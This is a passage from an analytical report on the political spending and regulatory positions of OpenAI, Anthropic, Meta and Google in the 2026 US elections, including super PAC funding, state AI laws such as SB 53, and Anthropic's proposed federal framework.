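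Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a group in the network, told Transformer on May 3 that OpenAI was one of four entities that had funded his project. He later added that "the corporate funders all have a say", though he dealt with the network's two leaders, Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, who ran Leading the Future and funded his group. A spokesman for the network denied that it had ever received money from OpenAI and said that Vlasto and Moffatt alone made the decisions. OpenAI said neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

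These statements may be less contradictory than they look. Leamer could have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for the Brockmans, as reporters often do. If Leading the Future funds his group, some of the Brockmans' money may have reached it even if they never donated to it. Leamer's remark that funders have a say is harder to reconcile with the spokesman's denial. Leamer had less reason to distort the truth, since he was not answering an accusation, but he may have known less about how his bosses made decisions.

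The network's changes of position could also be a sign of OpenAI's influence. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 shortly after OpenAI did, and after the bill had passed. Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act at around the same time, despite having spent millions against Bores. Transformer noted that these moves matched OpenAI's own. But the network had other reasons to soften its message. AI regulation was popular, and the network lost nothing by endorsing laws that had already passed.

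Brockman wrote in a Slack message that he had been thinking hard about how to "turn the ship" on the problem. He may have meant the network's policies, which would suggest he thought he could influence them, or he may have meant only the damage to OpenAI's reputation.

The claim that OpenAI's president donated in a personal capacity is accurate about whose money it was, and no public evidence shows OpenAI directing the network in 2026. But the claim is misleading about how the network began. OpenAI's chief lobbyist helped plan it, and the company's president paid for about a third of it. The network campaigned for the same preemption OpenAI wanted, so the company could benefit without contributing its own money. The public therefore had good reason to see the $25 million as part of OpenAI's politics.

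### Why Brockman stopped giving

Brockman's second $25 million was late before the staff protest became public. Leading the Future told the Times in February that the money would arrive by the end of March, but it did not. The meeting with Lehane was in May. Brockman may have had doubts, or employees may have been complaining privately for months.

Guardrails Alliance attributed the reversal to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. By the time the news came out in September, about a hundred Democratic campaign staffers had signed an open letter urging party leaders to refuse the network's money. But Brockman had already told his staff in June that he was stopping, so criticism after that could not have caused the decision, though it may have kept him from changing his mind.

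Brockman said on Slack that his reason was the effect on his colleagues. He did not say that preemption was a mistake, that Bores had been right about AI safety, or that the dangers Altman had described called for stricter laws. In a May interview he had said that he disagreed with some of the network's spending decisions, a complaint about its methods. As far as anyone has reported, he did not publicly say he had changed his mind about regulation or give money to the other side. The phrase "at this time" also left him free to give again.

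The withdrawal is therefore much better evidence of embarrassment than of belief in the warnings. It saved the Brockmans $25 million and removed a source of conflict at work, so it would have made sense even for someone who thought the warnings were nonsense. It also did little to weaken the network, which had plenty of money from Andreessen and Horowitz.

Embarrassment can still change what a company does. Employees objected before OpenAI dropped SB 3444 and published the June 1 statement, and their objections probably contributed to both. A frontier developer depends on a small number of researchers whom rivals would be glad to hire, so it may lose them if it ignores their objections. This pressure lasts only as long as the researchers care about the issue and can afford to leave.

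Altman's criticism of political spending was also mainly about results. In the October interview he said that putting AI companies' money into midterm campaigns was clearly not working. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) treated this remark as an admission of failure. Altman argued that such money would not make people like AI, and that the industry needed to fix the problems that worried them. He did distance himself from the investors trying to block strict rules, and he urged people who want to speed up AI to be more careful about losing control of it. But he spoke after his company's president had stopped giving and the network's money had become a liability to the candidates who took it.

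OpenAI still seeks to influence local politics. Yildirim cites an Axios report that the company is one of several backers of the American Infrastructure Alliance, a new group that plans to work with local politicians on standards for data centers and to prevent moratoriums on building them. The group will start work in 2027, after the midterm elections.

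## Anthropic: spending for regulation, and the charge of regulatory capture

In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports stricter rules for frontier developers and opposes preemption unless Congress enacts strong safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, says the company uses such warnings to get rules that would hold back its competitors.

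Amodei left OpenAI because he thought it did not take the dangers of AI seriously enough, according to Lawfare. Anthropic calls its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier. Its motives for supporting regulation are hard to judge because rules that restrain other developers would reduce the danger if Amodei is right about it, and might help Anthropic's business even if he is wrong.

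In January 2026 Amodei wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Semafor reported that these dangers included AI seizing power, autocratic governments using it for repression, and individuals building biological weapons.

### Support for state laws, mostly the milder ones

Anthropic's first big test on AI regulation was California's SB 1047. In July 2024 the company told lawmakers it would support the bill only if they amended it. It wanted them to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to penalize developers mainly for harm that had already happened, not for inadequate precautions. Lawmakers made many of the changes. In August Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this. The company never formally endorsed the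 bill, which Newsom vetoed.

Anthropic was more supportive of SB 1047 than OpenAI, which opposed it. But Anthropic asked California to give up some of the power to act before a disaster, and that power matters most when the disaster could be irreversible. The company argued that nobody yet knew enough about which precautions worked to write them into law.

In June 2025, while the ten-year moratorium was before the Senate, Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" in a New York Times op-ed. He proposed instead a federal transparency standard much like SB 53, and he was willing to let it preempt state laws once it was in place.

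Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said it would prefer a federal law but that AI would advance before Washington passed one. The endorsement helped the bill's supporters, since OpenAI had asked Newsom a month earlier for other ways to comply. The bill required little new work from Anthropic, which already published a safety framework and reports on its models, but it let California fine the company for breaking its published promises.

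In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei also counts New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws Anthropic backed. In June 2025, Anthropic had not taken an official position on the original RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but co-founder Jack Clark criticized it as too broad and said it could put smaller companies at risk.

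SB 315 required more of Anthropic than the California and New York laws did, because it added an outside audit. The liability shield in the other Illinois bill, SB 3444, conflicts with Anthropic's stated policy. The federal law the company proposes would leave developers open to lawsuits under state law even if they had followed every federal rule.

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic had supported laws that made it disclose more and, in Illinois, submit to an audit, but it had not clearly supported any bill that would let a state stop one of its models.

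### Public First and its donors

Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart of Utah and the Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma, founded Public First Action in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Carson is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Senior Anthropic employees reportedly joined discussions about setting up the network, much as OpenAI's Chris Lehane had advised the founders of Leading the Future.

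Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), is tied to three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and the Public First PAC mainly passes money to the other two. *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026) notes that the Democrats these PACs supported won in November, while most of the Republicans they supported lost.

By the end of June, the nonprofit had announced raising $80 million, including $20 million that came in within ten days. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* reported that the organizers credited a backlash against spending by pro-industry super PACs. Anthropic's second gift, in July, took the total past $100 million.

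The table draws on the PACs' pages in Transformer's tracker, including *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). It covers gifts through September 30, 2026, and spending through the start of December.

| Super PAC | From Public First Action | From Anthropic's chief executive and employees | Spent for or against candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | $1.0 million | $3.15 million | None |
| Jobs and Democracy | $15.4 million | $100,000 | $18.5 million |
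| Defending Our Values | $7.9 million | $105,000 | $7.9 million |

Public First Action therefore gave the super PACs about $24.3 million, roughly four fifths of what they raised from outside the network. Most of the people behind that money are anonymous.

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized this arrangement in the spring, when the sum was only $5.5 million, noting that Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue while hiding who pays for its campaigns. Leading the Future names the donors to its super PACs. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 openly, told Transformer that routing money through a nonprofit "seems pretty standard". The practice is standard, but that is a weak defense for a group whose main demand is that AI companies disclose more.

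Amodei gave the Public First PAC $1 million of his own money in May, and five Anthropic employees together gave it another $2.15 million. The largest gifts after his came from technical staff members Peter Lofgren ($999,900), Shauna Kravec ($500,000) and Jan Leike ($400,000), who leads research on making AI systems behave as intended. Leike also gave $100,000 to each of the other two PACs.

The timing suggests that much of the employees' $2.15 million was meant for ads supporting Alex Bores in the June 23 primary. Employees could pay for these ads, although the company could not. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, nearly all of the money arrived between June 8 and June 11. On June 12, the Public First PAC sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which spent most of its money supporting Bores.

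If the Brockmans' $25 million gift to Leading the Future counts as part of OpenAI's politics, Amodei's much smaller gift of $1 million should count as part of Anthropic's. Each was personal money from someone who helps set company policy, and each supported the policy his company favored at the time.

Other political giving by Anthropic's people looks more like that of an ordinary large company. In April 2026 Anthropic set up AnthroPAC, a conventional PAC that gives to candidates of both parties and takes voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year from each employee (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*). Co-founder Tom Brown gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC. *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz 2026) connects the gift with Anthropic's efforts to improve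 relations with the Trump administration. Shultz has no direct evidence of the motive, but the Senate Leadership Fund is not an AI safety group, so the gift is hard to explain as support for regulation.

### What the ban on election spending does

When Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million gift on February 12, it said the money would support public education about AI and promote safeguards, but did not mention any restriction. Reporters assumed the money was for the midterms. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) treated it as a campaign contribution, and Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) called the recipient a super PAC.

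Anthropic corrected this only in April, after a reporter asked whether the gift was legal. A spokesperson then said the company had barred Public First Action from using the money to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. In July, when Anthropic (2026) announced the second $20 million, it described the ban more broadly, saying neither gift could be used to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate.

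The restriction was probably more a legal precaution than a matter of principle. Anthropic is covered by the ban on political gifts by federal contractors because the Defense Department had awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Craig Holman of Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that a contractor would break the law if it gave money to a nonprofit and earmarked it for a super PAC (*New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole banning federal contractors*). He added that the FEC usually does not enforce the ban. It had fined one contractor $56,000 over a $300,000 donation to a super PAC. Anthropic did not take that risk, though any fine would probably have been small.

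The delay in disclosing the restriction helped Public First. Politicians who believed that Anthropic would pay for campaigns had less reason to fear Leading the Future, and other donors had more reason to give. Those donors made up for the absence of Anthropic's money, so Public First was not the "paper tiger" that Transformer had suggested in April it might be.

The ban keeps Anthropic's own money out of campaigns, but Anthropic's gift can still free up other donors' money for that purpose. Suppose Public First Action had planned to spend $10 million from other donors on polling, staff and educational ads. If Anthropic's gift paid for these things instead, the group could move the $10 million to its super PACs without breaking any promise.

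Anthropic's restricted money could also let the group spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Lawyers usually interpret tax law as requiring a 501(c)(4) to keep campaigning below half of its spending. With $60 million from other donors and nothing from Anthropic, the group could have spent just under $30 million on elections. Adding Anthropic's $40 million would raise its budget to $100 million and its limit to just under $50 million, all of which could come from the other donors.

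Public First Action did not need that extra room. It transferred $24.3 million to super PACs, less than the $30 million it could have spent without Anthropic's gifts, assuming the $80 million it announced in June all went to the nonprofit. Whether the gifts led it to transfer more depends on its plans for the other donors' money, which are private. The gifts probably freed some of that money, since a group founded to promote AI safeguards would have had to pay for some public education anyway.

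The line between education and campaigning is also unclear. Public First Action ran an ad that said "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Because the ad did not ask for votes, it may not count as political activity under tax rules. The group later announced a $15 million campaign around four Republicans who had backed AI guardrails, including Senators Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, both up for election in 2026 (Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*). It is also registered to report electioneering communications, broadcast ads that name a federal candidate shortly before an election (FEC's *PUBLIC FIRST ACTION INC*).

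Nobody outside Anthropic and Public First Action knows whether Anthropic's money paid for any of these ads. Their agreement is not public, so it is also unclear whether praising a senator during an election year would break it. Publishing the agreement would settle that question without harming either side.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) does not make this distinction. It combines money from Anthropic, OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen Horowitz's founders into a total of more than $180 million, and describes it as an effort to elect candidates who favor the donors' policies. That description contradicts the stated terms of Anthropic's gifts. But the group's underlying objection still applies, because a $40 million gift gives a company far more influence over AI policy than an ordinary voter has, even if every dollar pays for education and the cause is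 popular.

### The Advanced AI Framework

On June 10, 2026, within days of OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published its own proposal for a federal law. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would regulate any developer that trains models using more than 10^25 computing operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

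The computing threshold is a tenth of SB 53's. The spending test also covers companies that train powerful models before they have much revenue. SB 53 exempts these companies from its main duties. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies covered.

These developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the first three worse. Many of their other duties would resemble those in SB 53, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents within 15 days. Anthropic would add a requirement to publish a risk report every six months, with enough of the reasoning for a reader to judge the overall risk similarly to someone who had all the company's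 information.

An independent evaluator would review each report, with access to the unredacted version and to the developer's most capable models. The evaluator would publish its review and say whether it disagreed with the developer about the level of risk. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the yearly auditor would only check compliance. Because developers might hire the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic also suggests that a government agency rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases. But the outside review could finish after a model's release, so the public could be using a dangerous model before any outsider had evaluated it.

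### How the government could block a model

The most important difference from OpenAI's blueprint is that Anthropic would let the government stop a release. Under its main option, an agency could act against a developer in four situations:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations;
- its evaluator was not qualified or not independent enough;
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access;
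- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Fines for skipping an evaluation or failing to report an incident would rise with the company's global revenue, though Anthropic does not suggest a percentage. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is the same for every company.

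Anthropic also lists ways to keep the agency from abusing this power. Congress could require the agency to go to court for each remedy, with temporary orders in emergencies. Developers could have a right to equal treatment and a fast appeal.

One of these safeguards would weaken the plan considerably by forbidding the agency to act on its own assessment of a model's risk. If a developer and its evaluator concluded that a model was safe, but the government's scientists thought it could help someone start a pandemic, the agency could act only if the reports were missing or the evaluation was flawed. The FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced six weeks later, would not place that limit on the secretary of commerce. However, Anthropic offers the safeguard only as an option and says lawmakers can combine the options as they like.

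Anthropic has its own reasons to fear arbitrary power. According to Quartz, the government put the company on a national security blacklist for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the blacklisting in court. Two days after it published the framework, the Commerce Department used export controls against its two most advanced models. A rule that no developer may be penalized for reasons unrelated to the safety of its models would have helped Anthropic then, and it would also be a good rule for everyone else.

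In July Anthropic called the framework "the strongest policy proposal from any frontier lab or policymaker to date". The framework went further than OpenAI's blueprint, but the claim is harder to defend when compared with policymakers' bills. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act, which came out two days later, also covers a model's development and internal use.

Anthropic says Congress should not preempt state law unless it enacts rules at least as strong as "the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, Anthropic wants federal law to displace only state rules on the same specific tasks, such as testing models for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators. It also wants courts to resolve doubtful cases in favor of the states. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company summary published alongside Amodei's essay, lists child safety and consumer protection among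 the subjects states should keep.

This is much more than Amodei had asked for a year earlier, when he thought a federal transparency standard could replace state laws. Someone who wanted a deal might reasonably complain that Anthropic keeps asking for more. Anthropic says it did so because its models became more dangerous in the meantime. Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

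It's not clear that the FRONTIER Act would meet the condition, because its federal duties are delayed and its deeper audits apply only to the very largest developers. The condition is also vague, because "the strongest measures" in a list of options could mean several different laws.

### Amodei's calls to slow down

Amodei called for stricter regulation as 2026 went on. In January he mainly asked for transparency rules and controls on chip exports to China. In his June essay he wrote that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation of AI". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that President Trump had just signed an order for voluntary federal reviews, and that Amodei wanted mandatory testing instead.

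The company had gone further in its June 4 research report, *When AI Builds Itself*. The report warned that AI systems could design and train their own successors within two years and called on major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

In September Amodei publicly called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. Their support made the proposal more credible, since no company wants to slow down alone, but it did not commit any of them to act.

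Amodei turned the idea into proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training as well as risky releases. A developer that had built a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

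The waiting period would probably burden Anthropic more than any other part of the proposal. AI systems already do a growing share of the research at frontier developers, so a company that couldn't use its best model for up to three months would work somewhat more slowly. The rule would slow the leaders most, because they reach each new level first, while a company further behind could use the time to catch up. It would be strange for a leading developer to propose this rule to protect its lead. On the other hand, if all the leaders waited equally often, none of them would lose much ground to the others.

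### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks made his best-known attack in October 2025, after Clark published an essay about his fear of advanced AI. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. He used the phrase "regulatory capture" again about Amodei's November plan. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* cited a Wall Street Journal report on the July gift in which critics said Anthropic wanted regulation to hinder competition.

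The economic argument behind the charge is sound. Safety tests, reports and lawyers cost roughly the same for a large developer as for a small one. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company that brings in $10 billion and 2 percent at one that brings in $500 million. Anthropic also has a head start, because it already does much of what SB 53 and its own framework would require.

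Amodei replied that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main requirements, and that hurting start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. When it announced its first gift to Public First Action, Anthropic said that good rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself.

This mostly answers the charge as Sacks made it. Neither SB 53 nor Anthropic's framework imposes duties on start-ups that build apps on someone else's model or train small models of their own. The framework would cover only a few companies. Several of them have far more money than Anthropic had when it started, and Google can afford to write a risk report.

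The charge is stronger against other parts of Anthropic's agenda. Under the framework, the government could order a developer to restrict a model already in use. Anthropic could comply because it sells access to models on its own servers, but a developer that had published its model's weights could not, because anyone might have a copy. Strict enforcement would therefore favor Anthropic over developers that give their weights away. There is also a safety reason for strict enforcement, since nobody can recall a published model that turns out to be dangerous.

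Anthropic also wants tighter export controls on chips and action against distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Both policies would directly hurt Chinese competitors. The company defends them on national security grounds, and they may well be justified, but they would help Anthropic commercially even if AI posed no danger of catastrophe.

The spending test could also hurt Anthropic's rivals. A new laboratory that spent $1 billion on research and had almost no sales would face the same duties as Anthropic. If the danger comes from the model, it would be a mistake to exempt the laboratory because it had few customers. But such a laboratory is also the kind of company most likely to threaten Anthropic's position.

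### The value of a reputation for safety

Anthropic may profit from its warnings even if no law passes. A reputation for caution can attract businesses that worry about what a model might do and researchers who care about safety. Claiming that AI is almost unimaginably powerful is also good advertising for a company that sells it. When Amodei published his January essay, Quartz said it also read as a positioning statement.

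Fudan University's article pointed to the timing of Anthropic's June call for a pause, which came days after the company had reportedly filed confidentially to go public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. The timing is suspicious, but it's not obvious how the call would have helped the share sale, because investors pay for expected growth and Anthropic was proposing to slow its own industry down.

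Anthropic's reputation has also harmed the company. Its stance on military use led to the blacklisting, and its opposition to preemption put it in conflict with an administration that could hurt it in other ways. A company that cared only about profit might have given its $40 million to a less controversial cause, or given nothing and let the other companies argue with the White House. These consequences make the claim that Anthropic is merely advertising less convincing. They don't show which of its own warnings Anthropic believes, since a company could refuse to build autonomous weapons without fearing that AI will escape human control.

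The most serious evidence against Anthropic is that it withdrew a safety promise. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, the company said it would pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026, the month of its first gift to Public First Action, it replaced that policy with one without this unconditional promise. The new version kept other commitments, added regular risk reports, and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. But the promise to pause could have constrained Anthropic the most, and the company dropped it as its models were becoming more dangerous.

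Anthropic's defense was that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. If that is true, a promise to pause unilaterally could make a catastrophe more likely, and it makes sense to ask for a law that binds every developer. Amodei spent the rest of the year asking for one. The argument is consistent with his warnings, but it would also suit a company that did not want to stop. Under the new policy, Anthropic can keep building more powerful models as long as its competitors do, and no federal statute yet requires independent confirmation that those models are safe.

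## Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI

Meta put $65 million of company money into state elections in 2025. That is more than Anthropic has given to Public First Action, and unlike Anthropic's gifts, it could be spent on campaign ads. Google has also paid for campaign ads in California. Microsoft has relied on lobbyists and trade associations, and xAI has relied on lawsuits.

The leaders of these four developers have said very different things about the dangers of AI. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has warned about them for more than a decade. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, once called for the government to license the most capable models. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has warned about AI less than the other three.

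### Meta's committees for state races

Meta launched a committee for California races in August 2025 and a national one, the American Technology Excellence Project, in September. It now lists four such groups on its website. All are 527 organizations, political groups named for a section of the tax code. Like super PACs, they can raise and spend unlimited company money, but they report to the Internal Revenue Service or state regulators instead of the FEC because they work on state races.

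| Committee | Known targets | Money received | Known spending and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Technology Excellence Project | State candidates of both parties | $45 million, later refunding $22 million | About $6 million to other 527 groups |
| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across (Meta) California | California | $20 million, later refunding $3 million | $1.2 million for Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor |
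| Forge the Future Project | Texas Republicans | $2.75 million by March 31, 2026 | $1.36 million by the same date; the candidate it spent most on lost |
| Making Our Tomorrow | Illinois Democrats | $2.8 million | About $750,000; one of its four candidates won |

The two smaller committees probably got most of their money from the American Technology Excellence Project, which passed on $6 million, close to what the two together reported receiving. Their receipts should therefore not be added to the $65 million. ProPublica's *California*, a page of totals from tax filings, shows that Meta itself had given about $46 million to 527 groups, almost all of it in the single $45 million payment.

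In Illinois's March 2026 primary, Making Our Tomorrow backed Paul Kendrick, who won, and three candidates who lost, including sitting legislator Jamie Andrade. IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard* called this a "dismal showing". The three losing candidates also had support from a sports betting PAC whose candidates won seven of their ten races, so the losses are weak evidence that voters were punishing AI money in particular. ProPublica's *Making Our Tomorrow* puts the committee's spending slightly lower, at $694,332.

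The Texas committee spent almost 40 percent of its candidate money, about $495,000, on Kelly Hancock, who was running for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer. The other beneficiaries were three state Senate candidates, who got between $152,000 and $194,000 each, and eight House candidates, who got less than $40,000 each, according to Waltens, a reporter at Texas Scorecard. Hancock lost the Republican primary to Don Huffines, according to results published by The Texas Tribune (2026).

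The Texas comptroller certifies which data centers qualify for a sales tax exemption but does not write AI laws. Meta owns data center campuses in the state. The company has not explained the choice, but data centers are a more likely reason than rules on frontier models.

Meta's committees returned $25 million to the company in July and August 2026, according to a New York Times report described in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). That left $40 million, the same amount Anthropic had given to Public First Action. A Meta spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them. Meta may have decided its support was hurting candidates, since data centers had become so unpopular. It may also have given the committees more than they could use. ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* shows the Texas committee had spent only half its money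 by the end of March, after the primary.

### Why Meta chose state legislatures

Meta launched the national committee less than three months after the Senate voted down the moratorium, which had been a top priority for the company. Without a federal ban on state AI laws, Meta could still try to elect state legislators who would pass fewer of them. A company spokesperson said states had introduced 1,100 technology bills that year and that poorly written laws could hurt the United States in its race with China, according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025). Axios noted that state legislatures pass technology bills much more easily than Congress, which rarely does.

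State races are also cheap. In Texas, Meta's committee spent between $9,000 and $38,000 on each of its state House candidates, which would be very little in a race for Congress. Meta's federal PAC, which cannot use company money for its contributions, has much less to spend. contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc* found that the PAC gave $663,200 to 148 current members of Congress from 2021 to 2026, an average of about $4,500 each.

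AI was only one reason for the spending. Meta said the national committee would also promote American technology companies and parents' control over what their children do online. The company wants app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's approval for children's downloads, which would move much of that work from Meta to Apple and Google. A legislator who agreed with Meta on child safety or data centers might still vote for a law on catastrophic risk.

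### Results in California

Meta's money seems to have had the most effect in California. CalMatters reported that the company spent nearly $30 million on politics there in 2025, including the $20 million for its own committee and a record sum on lobbying. In 2026 a separate committee, California Leads, got most of its money from Meta and Google and spent $17 million supporting moderate Democrats against more left-wing ones. Grow California, whose main donors are the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, spent $24 million in the same way. Wolffe (2026), in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races*, found that the two groups accounted for 30 percent of all independent spending on the state's legislative races and that almost all of their candidates won.

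The most striking case was the 67th Assembly District, near Los Angeles. Ada Briceño, a labor leader endorsed by the state Democratic Party, led another Democrat, Mark Pulido, by a wide margin in her campaign's own polling. California sends the top two finishers in a primary to the general election, whatever their party. Between April 9 and the primary on June 2, outside groups spent $9.2 million attacking Briceño and promoting Pulido, most of it from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Two card rooms spent $500,000 supporting Briceño. Pulido advanced and won the seat in November. Briceño told Wolffe that the money was "absolutely" the reason he made it past the primary. As the losing candidate, she has a motive to say so, and outsiders can't check her polls, but $9.2 million could easily decide an Assembly primary that few people follow.

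Elsewhere the high win rate is less impressive. Political analysts told KQED that the tech-funded groups had mostly won by supporting Democrats in safe Democratic districts (*Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins*). Beating a Republican there is almost no evidence that the money mattered, while beating another Democrat, as in Pulido's race, is stronger evidence. Jackie Elward, a union-backed Democrat north of San Francisco, beat a Democrat who had nearly $4 million of support from a super PAC funded by two billionaires, not by Meta.

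The results in California also differ from those in the rest of the country. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI super PACs had struggled to turn their spending into victories. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an *In These Times* opinion article, went further, saying that technology companies and their executives had largely lost. Neither description fits the California legislature, where at least nine new members won with business support. California Leads backed some Democrats against others, so the national swing toward Democrats did not hurt it as it hurt groups backing Republicans.

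Nine members are a small part of a 120-member legislature, and nobody yet knows how they will vote on AI. CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026) reported that technology companies were trying to shape half a dozen data center bills and rules on AI. Larsen spent on the same side as Meta in Pulido's race but also funded a campaign for Alex Bores in New York, so a donor can evidently want both business-friendly Democrats in Sacramento and strict rules for frontier developers.

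### Whether Meta's spending contradicts its statements

Zuckerberg did not sign the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. In 2017 he called talk of AI doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity. If Meta's leaders think a catastrophe is very unlikely, they, like Marc Andreessen, can spend money opposing state AI laws without contradicting themselves.

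But Meta and its leaders have also acknowledged serious risks from AI. In the safety framework it published in February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a "critical" risk, such as enabling a biological attack, if the company could not reduce that risk. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns". Alexandr Wang, whom he had just hired to lead the company's AI work, had co-written a paper that spring warning about bioterrorism and loss of control.

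A company that holds these views should be able to accept SB 53, which mainly requires it to publish and follow a safety framework. Meta called the law a positive step when Governor Newsom signed it, but three months earlier it had wanted a moratorium that would have made the law unenforceable. It also refused that July to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes safety rules for the most capable models. Joel Kaplan, Meta's policy chief, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI law. Kaplan, a Republican, announced in October 2026 that he was leaving, shortly before an election that Democrats expected to win (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta shifts policy chief ahead of US midterm elections*).

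Meta's position is consistent if the company means that it will set its own limits. Zuckerberg signed the voluntary White House Accord in September 2026, and Meta calls for "smart regulation" on its website without saying what the rules should require. Meta has given few warnings about AI, so its spending is not evidence that it doesn't believe them, but the spending leaves the public relying on Meta's word that it will keep the few promises it has made.

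Meta's group memberships are weak evidence of its position on preemption. Meta says on its website that membership doesn't mean it endorses everything a group does. It lists NetChoice, which fought New York's RAISE Act, but also the National Conference of State Legislatures, which opposed the moratorium. Meta's funding of American Edge, which ran ads supporting the moratorium, is better evidence.

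### Google and Demis Hassabis

Hassabis told The Guardian in October 2023 that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. He suggested starting with an international panel like the one on climate, and eventually creating a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In September 2026 he backed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown.

Google has asked for much less in its lobbying. The company opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, it asked the federal government to preempt state laws on frontier models and set up one national framework focused on national security. It also argued that developers often cannot see or control how others use their models and should not be liable for misuse. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, complained in a television interview that November about the more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures.

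Google's lobbying could support preemption and still match Hassabis's warnings, because someone who wants an international body to oversee AI could reasonably prefer one federal law to fifty state laws. That depends on how strict the federal law would be, and on this point Google's trade associations are further from Hassabis than the company's own statements are. INCOMPAS, whose members include Google, lobbied for the ten-year moratorium. Shaw found that the Information Technology Industry Council, another of Google's associations, has lobbied for a federal framework that would preempt state laws, limit developers' liability and keep safety standards voluntary, which is very different from nuclear inspections.

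Google's federal lobbying reports are not enough to determine what the company asked for, because it doesn't have to disclose which side it took. Route Fifty (2026) reported that Google spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying in California in 2025, on several subjects including generative AI.

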